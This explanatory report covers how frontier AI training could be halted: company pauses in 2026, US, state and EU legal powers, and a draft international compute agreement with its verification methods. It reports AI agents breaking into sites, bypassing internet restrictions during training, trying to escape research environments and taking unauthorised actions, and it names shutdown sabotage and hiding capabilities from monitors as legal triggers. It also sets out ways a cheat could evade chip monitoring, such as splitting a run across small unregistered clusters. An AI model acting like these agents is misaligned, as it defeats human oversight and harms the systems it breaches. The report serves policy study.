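It would be safer to assume that a successor isn't corrigible until somebody has tested it. People still decide when to start large training runs and when a new model may do research, and these decisions are natural points for testing. Under full recursive self-improvement, people would no longer have those points.

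### Does computability theory rule out containment?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible in theory as well as in practice. Arguments of this kind rest on the halting problem, which is about whether a program finishes on its own, not whether people can stop it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever.

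Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given program would ever harm people. Take any harmless program and add a harmful action at the very end. The new program does harm only if the original one finishes, so the checker would also solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist. A superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, so its overseers couldn't avoid the problem by checking only a few simple cases.

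The mathematics is sound, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, but particular programs are often easy to judge. For example, a program that adds two numbers and prints the answer will clearly finish. Engineers can also write software under strict rules, such as a fixed limit on every loop, so that it always finishes.

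A real checker could also be cautious, approving only programs it could prove safe and rejecting everything else. It would reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, and Turing's result does not rule out such a checker.

People don't have to predict what a program will do in order to stop it. An operator can cut the power after an hour without knowing whether the program would ever have finished. Petrie's chips would stop when their usage allowance ran out, whatever program they were running. Stopping a system is only useful if it hasn't already done its damage or copied itself elsewhere.

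For frontier models, the obstacle is practical. A cautious checker would need a proof of how a model with billions of learned numbers will behave in situations nobody has listed, and no one knows how to produce one. A government that required such a proof would not approve any frontier model today.

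## Who has the authority to order a halt, and has anyone used it?

As far as the public record shows, no government has ordered a company to stop training a frontier model. The closest case was a US export-control order in June 2026, which took two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours but left the company free to train new ones. AI companies can stop their own work whenever they like, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so for days or weeks in 2026.

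### What the companies promised

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't put the matching safeguards in place in time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a similar pledge to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep within those limits. But each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

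Version 3 of Anthropic's policy is weaker. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a piece of fiction, quotes the relevant clause. It requires Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up its lead. Amodei puts the gap between the leading American companies at a few months at most, so the clause could hardly require a longer pause than that, and it would require none if Anthropic were level with OpenAI. This limit makes some sense, since a company that stops alone may only give a rival the lead. But it also makes the commitment weakest when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

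Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was meant to gain the power to choose and remove most of the board. In theory, its trustees could replace directors who refused to stop. *Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and long-term benefit* quotes a passage arguing that the trust's influence is limited because the directors it picks will face much the same incentives as the others.

### What the companies did in 2026

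OpenAI stopped the most. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company first halted development in July, after its models broke into Hugging Face. In mid-August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. This was probably the July pause, because Condon counts only two pauses in the three months to late September.

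The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got limited access to the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether it ought to stop. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's procedures now give staff half an hour to rule out a false alarm.

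OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and gave up on training the affected model. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left OpenAI to judge whether its own condition had been met. Teams of AI agents tried to escape from the company's research environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

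The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts this pause at 11 days, apparently counting from the incident itself. Condon dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted only about six days.

OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google does not appear to have announced a comparable pause. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies during a test in May.

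In August, in its first stop of the year, Anthropic suspended only some cybersecurity tests and high-risk training environments after its models had taken unauthorised actions. It later resumed most of the training with better monitoring and isolation. The source is *Axios* (2026), a summary of Axios' coverage by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

Anthropic's delay in November was longer. It put off initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had raised the safety and security standard it required before training and needed time to meet it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on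 top of dozens already moved. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

OpenAI's pause was much shorter than Anthropic's but may have slowed the self-improvement loop more. Anthropic's existing models could continue doing research during its delay, and Lifland expected the delay to slow progress by only a few days. OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools, which they need for most research work. That could have set its research back by close to the full length of the pause, unless its older models took over the work.

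### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. The heads of the leading companies may therefore not be free to agree on a joint halt, even if they all want one.

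The November essay turned the plan into five principles for an American law:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
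3. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, using waiting periods.
5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The second and fifth would give a government a clear power to stop a training run before it starts, which no government has today. They also go much further than anything Anthropic does voluntarily. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day waiting period, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The comparison is harsh but not far off for Anthropic's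 own steps. It is less fair to the proposed law, which regulators could use to stop a training run altogether.

The embedded evaluators are the part of the plan furthest along. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has committed to do the same. Amodei's model is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Dave Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, replies that banks put up with supervisors only because the law requires it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also raises a concern about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply there, and that those who earn as much will depend on funders with a stake in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron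 before Enron collapsed.

METR's record is better than that comparison suggests, since it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast the company was speeding up. But it could do so only because Anthropic gave it access. Companies have given less access than they promised, which Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes mostly to trade secrets, not bad faith. A legal right of access would help with both problems.

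OpenAI answered Amodei's November essay within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve. To pass each capability threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient, starting with proof that people can still monitor the model. The statement doesn't name anyone who would enforce this, or a law that would require it.

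OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is convenient, but it mainly reflects initial training. Post-training could make a model much more capable while hardly changing its perplexity, so detecting those gains would depend heavily on the "other evaluations" that OpenAI would use alongside it.

### What the US government can compel

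The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic rules before seeking an international agreement. A reader's comment on the group's blog questions its view that the government could already require companies to slow down. No federal statute explicitly mentions training runs or limits on capability, so a president would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court recently read the first Act narrowly, ruling 6–3 that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. Nobody has used either Act to slow down a technology.

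The government did use export controls to halt access to released models. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Mint's *Anthropic 'abruptly' disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was apparently concerned about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in finding software vulnerabilities.

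The order shows that the US government can stop a release very quickly. It only partly disrupted Anthropic's own work, since American employees could keep using both models. A similar order covering a model still in training might badly disrupt a company with many foreign researchers, but it would be a roundabout way to halt training. Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the national security concern. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that the company said government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a clear and transparent process set out in statute.

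Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on federal vetting of the most advanced models before release. Vetting is voluntary, so a company can decline it and still release its model. The review lasts up to 30 days. An earlier proposal would have allowed 90, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, is broader but no more binding. The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an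 independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop anything. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to keep a working off switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants the current Congress to pass it before its term ends that month.

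Officials could issue an order only after an incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers, which include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its capabilities from monitors, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to cut the system's compute or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, and inspectors could check that it had.

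The bill has large gaps as a way to halt self-improvement. It covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. A system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Unless regulators treat a new model as a version of an old one, the bill could fail to cover the newest and most capable models for their first months.

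The fine for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. That would ruin a company near the $500 million threshold, but a company that earned much more than $7.3 billion a year from a model could pay the fine and keep the model running.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly in an emergency. He also fears that companies would meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety, as he told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The June order took effect the same day, which is some evidence against his first point. As for his second, requiring companies to keep a working off switch doesn't seem likely to make them careless about everything else.

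### State and European law

American states mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law creates an official who can order a halt. The disclosures may also be of limited use. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that a company can submit one document for the law and follow another in practice.

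Federal law might override these rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on audits and incident reporting, would as introduced bar states from imposing new obligations in those areas. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws, but had not published a new text by late November. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas.

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict the model's availability in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and it may not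 cover a model at all if a company uses it only for its own research.

| Power | Can it stop training? | Can it stop internal use? | Can it stop release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company's own decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US export-control order of June 2026 | No | Only by foreign nationals | Yes |
| Voluntary federal review | No | No | Delays it up to 30 days, if the company agrees |
| White House Accord | No | No | No |
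| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | No | Only for systems also offered to outsiders | Yes, after an incident |
| California and New York laws | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes, in the EU |
| Amodei's proposed law (not yet a bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Governments are best equipped to stop the public from using a model. But self-improvement depends on training and internal use, and only people at the AI companies have clear authority to halt those.

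### Why they might not use it

Warning signs are rarely clear when somebody has to decide whether to halt. In early 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety team warned that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told staff to take as long as they needed to evaluate it, and the model turned out to be less risky than they had feared, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*. Checking was the right decision, but after a few such alarms the next delay is harder to justify. OpenAI's staff had better evidence in September, when an agent had already got around its restrictions, but they still took hours to stop it.

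A pause also costs money. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it gives no figure. The comment that quotes Anthropic's version 3 clause includes a guess that a stricter pause, in which the company couldn't finish training its next model until it fixed serious safety problems, would reduce its valuation by perhaps $2 billion a day. But when Amodei announced Anthropic's actual delay, eleven days after the company went public, its shares rose 15.9% that day.

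One day's trading after a single announcement is weak evidence of how investors would treat a long halt. They may have seen this delay as a sign of good management because it was short and research continued. Still, the rise makes it harder for an executive to argue that investors would punish any pause.

Another reason to hesitate before halting a model is that customers may depend on it. After the June order, National Law Review warned businesses that their software might be calling the disabled models without their knowledge, through internal tools or systems that switch to the latest model automatically. The damage was probably limited because Fable 5 had been widely available for only a few days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much more disruptive. The AI Kill Switch Act sensibly allows officials to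 require that companies move customers to a backup or an earlier version.

The US government's main reason for not ordering a halt is competition with China. Asked about AI safety in September, Trump said America would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. A president who thinks this way may not use even a strong legal power to order a halt.

### Should companies set their own pace?

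Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that commercial ambition comes first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise any that get in its way. He would rather regulators used powers they already have, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

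In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would suit it. He and Karpf distrust the company for similar reasons, but Karpf wants the government to regulate the industry more firmly, while Sacks has mostly wanted it to regulate less. Less regulation would leave the companies in charge of their own pace.

The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy supports Karpf. Anthropic promised to pause, and later made the promise depend on its lead. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, also supports him. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Six weeks later Amodei proposed letting regulators block training whenever a risk was unacceptable, which is a far better test for a danger that officials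 may not be able to prove in time.

Amodei replies that he doesn't want companies to regulate themselves either. The November essay says that nobody should trust self-regulation by big technology companies as a complete solution, and that only a law can make all of them comply. It also says that obeying such a law shouldn't protect a company from being sued, a protection that a company trying to write its own rules would surely want.

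Karpf is right that companies shouldn't have the final say. But every halt to frontier training in 2026 came from a company, and waiting for Congress would have meant no halts. Until a law passes, it makes sense to welcome voluntary pauses and to ask that outsiders judge when they should end. Anthropic has promised to extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and for now only Anthropic will decide whether that progress is enough.

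## Could a worldwide halt be checked and enforced?

If governments ordered a worldwide halt, the United States and China would each want evidence that the other had stopped. They could probably get that evidence within weeks for the largest data centres, which are very hard to hide. Small groups of chips and research that needs little compute are much harder to check, and some of the tools that might help exist only as designs.

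### Why plans for a halt focus on chips

Developing AI takes algorithms, data, skilled people, electricity and chips. Algorithms and data take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses, but AI chips are specialised and frontier training takes thousands of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, therefore suggests that inspectors could account for compute less intrusively than for the other resources. Barnett and colleagues compared five plans for a halt, and all five depend on controlling compute in some way.

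AI chips also come from very few places, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Inspectors at these plants could record each new chip and track it to a data centre they already monitor.

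China is building its own chip supply chain, which is still small. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships. Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, so the later a halt starts, the more Chinese factories will probably matter to it.

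### Where the chips are now

Analysts can estimate the size of a large data centre without the owner's help. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's analysts measured the cooling equipment on satellite images to work out how much heat the site could remove, and from that how much electricity its computers could use. Parked cars, blurred fans and water vapour above the cooling towers helped them judge which buildings were running.

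Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI compared its power estimate with the size of the site's electrical substation and backup generators. By Epoch AI's records, Horinger is now about as big as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024.

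Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. A rival government watching by satellite would have had 20 months' warning.

National totals are much less certain. ServerNews reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them rented from data centres abroad. That leaves about 3.6 million in China, and Horinger holds about 2% of those. If every other Chinese site were as big, there would be more than 40 of them, but many are probably smaller, which would make the number higher. The estimate also includes smuggled chips, whose owners have a strong reason not to report them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless somebody collects information on who the customers are.

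Inspectors would also have to look beyond the AI companies. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and an owner who has never trained a frontier model could rent or sell chips to someone who wants to train one.

### What authorities would need to control

Authorities would need the capacity to restrict training and, if dangerous models already existed, post-training and inference too. Barnett and colleagues list 35 possible tools for this and grade each one by whether the technology is ready. Fifteen need no new technology, twelve need significant work, and eight lack even a working prototype. The table gives some examples from 2025:

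| No technological hurdle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking chip shipments | Moving chips into declared data centres | Secure location tracking built into chips |
| Inspecting and monitoring data centres | Inspecting chip factories | Chips that enforce rules on their own use |
| Shutting chip factories | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Monitoring work through software |
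| Whistleblowers and espionage | Defining and banning dangerous research | Monitoring consumer computers |

A tool in the first column could still be politically impossible to use. Closing TSMC's plants, for example, would require no new technology, but Taiwan would have to agree.

The simplest plan in the comparison is to stop making new AI chips. Rival governments could check this independently, without having to find out what existing chips were doing, because chip factories are large, fragile and few. But the plan works by itself only if the world doesn't yet have enough chips to build dangerous AI. That was a reasonable hope in 2025, when Barnett and colleagues expected AI compute to grow tenfold in two years. OpenAI alone now has around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which makes it more doubtful.

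### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have written a full draft of an international agreement led by the United States and China. It limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses:

| Size of the run, in operations | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Above 10²² | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
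| Above 10²³ | Banned for models that existed before the agreement |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned for new models |

For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. A new technical body could grant exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

The top limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They instead chose a training size they expect to be safe with current algorithms, and left a margin in case algorithms improve.

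The draft also requires owners to keep any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Each country would have 120 days to find these groups, move them to declared facilities and register them. It would then have to give two weeks' notice before moving any.

How long would a group of chips just at the size limit need to break the training limit? An H100 can do at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that suits AI training, and a well-run project might achieve half of that. Sixteen of them would manage 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Reaching 10²⁴ would take 63 million seconds, which is two years. This table repeats the calculation for larger sites and adds Scher and colleagues' rough view of how hard each would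 be to find:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ | Finding the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | Probably difficult |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |

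The two years needed to train a new model from scratch are a good barrier, but the barrier is much weaker for someone who modifies an existing model. Sixteen unregistered chips could reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks, starting from one of the flagship models whose weights Chinese companies have already published. The owners would be breaking the rules from the second week, when they passed 10²² operations without approval, but no inspector would be there to notice. Since developers now get much of their progress from post-training, this seems a more likely way to cheat than a two-year training run. The draft also limits memory in these small groups of chips, which would make it awkward to modify the largest models.

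A halt would be easier to enforce if dangerous training needs far more than 10²⁴ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 1,000 chips more than three years, and 10,000 chips about four months. Cheats would then need a site large enough that intelligence agencies could probably find it. The agreement could also survive some small violations, because the legal limit would be well below the level of real danger, though nobody knows how far below.

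### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were doing only what their owners said, and that there were no large undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this, which they call layers:

| Layer | What it would provide | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | A secure record of what each chip ran | Basic versions exist, but a determined government could probably defeat them |
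| Network taps | A copy of the data passing between chips | Designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of how much computing a site did | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start now |
| Intelligence agencies | Evidence from spies, satellites and intercepted messages | Already working |

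The sensor layer would work like a financial audit. A data centre's owner declares every job its chips ran. Inspectors rerun a sample of those jobs on secure computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. They also estimate the site's total computing from its power use. If the declared jobs account for only 80% of that total, the owner has to explain the other 20%.

A chip owner could try to pass off training as permitted inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests for this using recordings of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and other work, with some of the training disguised as inference. This is the right sort of test, but it covers one chip in a laboratory, while real inspections may have to cover 100,000 chips whose owner is trying to fool the meters.

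Network taps are less developed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record traffic for later checks in a way both sides could trust, but the device is still a schematic design.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ideal security features for chips, ones that could resist a government trying to cheat without getting caught. They think developers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if authorities were already tracking the chips. In a pilot with Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests using a feature that lets an outsider test a model without seeing its weights. Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could break the current versions of this feature.

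Inspectors could check a registered chip's location sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a method that measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets an answer within 4 milliseconds of sending its request, the chip must be within 400 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds. The owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but could not make it seem closer. The method is useful for catching smugglers, but it only works on registered chips.

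For now, people would do most of the checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include verification built into chips. Nuclear oversight offers good precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with the help of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. American regulators station two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, so keeping a permanent inspector in a data centre would not be radical.

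Inspectors could also rely on slow cables between chips to limit training. With the algorithms of 2025, chips need to exchange far more data for training than for inference. If a data centre replaced its fast cables with slow ones, its chips could still be used to answer customers' questions but would be nearly useless for ordinary training.

Strong checks in one place don't make up for weak ones in another. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching illegal training at a declared site and a 40% chance of finding a secret site, someone trying to cheat would sensibly build the secret site and face about a 40% chance of being caught, however good the cameras at the declared sites were.

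### Hidden sites and unregistered chips

Power use reveals large sites but not small ones. At Horinger's efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 21 megawatts and 1,000 would draw about 2 megawatts. Sixteen would draw 34 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars draw. Xataka reports that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a hidden site using them would need less than half as much power.

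The bigger problem is the number of chips that already exist. If inspectors accounted for 99% of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents in China, the missing 36,000 could complete a run a hundred times the draft's top limit in about a month. If they accounted for 99.9%, the same run would take the missing chips almost eleven months. China would have the same worry about America's much larger stock.

Some plans rely on tracking only new chips, because these soon outnumber old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, since each side would assume the other was hiding chips. Their argument is persuasive for a strict halt, but it makes the agreement depend on governments searching their own territory thoroughly, and a government that wanted to cheat could search badly on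 purpose.

A secret project would also need staff, who might report it. Suppose it employed 200 people and each had a 1% chance of reporting it during a year. The chance that nobody did would be 13%. If the government chose loyal people and threatened their families, and each person's chance of reporting fell to 0.1%, the chance that nobody did would rise to 82%. Baker and colleagues reasonably describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear.

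Nuclear treaties suggest that inspections can work well without being perfect. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons. They think even one superintelligence would be too many, so the agreement they propose would have to work better than that treaty.

### Training spread over many places

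In ordinary training, chips share their adjustments to the weights after every batch of data, so they need very fast connections. With newer methods, each site can train its own copy of the model for a long stretch before combining its changes with those from other sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research showing that developers can now distribute large-scale training with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. This weakens the slow-cable measure and also lets people train a model without a large site that satellites could spot.

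Someone could link groups of 16 H100s, each group small enough to escape registration. Eight groups could do 10²⁴ operations in three months if linking them lost no efficiency, and would cost about $4 million at 2025 prices. This would break the agreement, because under the draft, chips that work together count as a single cluster wherever they are. But it would be hard to detect, since eight groups in separate office basements, with modest electricity bills, wouldn't look like a frontier AI project.

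Doing a run a hundred times larger in the same three months would take 800 groups, with 12,800 chips costing about $400 million. Buying the chips, renting 800 premises and keeping the equipment running would leave a lot of evidence. If linking the sites wasted half their capacity, these numbers would double. Distributed training therefore seriously undermines a limit of 10²⁴ operations, but is less of a threat to a much higher one.

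*The Closing Window* (2026) considers several responses. Authorities could cap the memory in unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which owners must register them, though a lower threshold would make tracking more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but a competent cheat might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for these projects directly. The memory cap seems the best place to start because it makes large models harder to train in small clusters without anyone having to read people's internet traffic.

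Developers who rent chips could use the same methods to split a training run between several cloud companies, keeping each part below the reporting limit, just as money launderers split up deposits. Cloud companies could stop this only by sharing information about their customers.

Sceptics think these problems will eventually defeat the approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all such infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. The paper also warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. This is a strong objection to a permanent system based on counting chips, but a weaker one to a halt in the next few years, while the most capable models still come from enormous sites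 like Colossus 2.

### Research that needs few chips

An agreement that limited only chips would leave people free to find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result to about a seventh. Another advance of that size would let 16 chips do in about 100 days what now takes them two years. It might also come without warning, since it is hard to tell from outside whether a few people have a good idea.

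The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. When inspectors reviewed medium-sized training runs for approval, they would also look for unfamiliar techniques, which might be a sign of banned research.

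The research ban is the most troubling part of the plan because governments would watch many people who had done nothing wrong, and officials would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to study. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think unrestricted development carries a greater risk of concentrating power. They compare the ban to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, though the comparison is imperfect because an AI researcher can do a lot with a laptop and a few rented chips.

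The draft would also leave room for AI systems to do AI research. Published in November 2025, it concentrates on training and would keep inference with existing models legal. Scher and colleagues say that controlling inference would require more invasive measures. They wanted a halt before AI could do much of the work of building better AI, but by August 2026 Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Under the draft, a company could keep running its current models on monitored chips. Meters could show that the chips were running a model, but not whether the model was helping a customer with a tax return or designing a better training algorithm.

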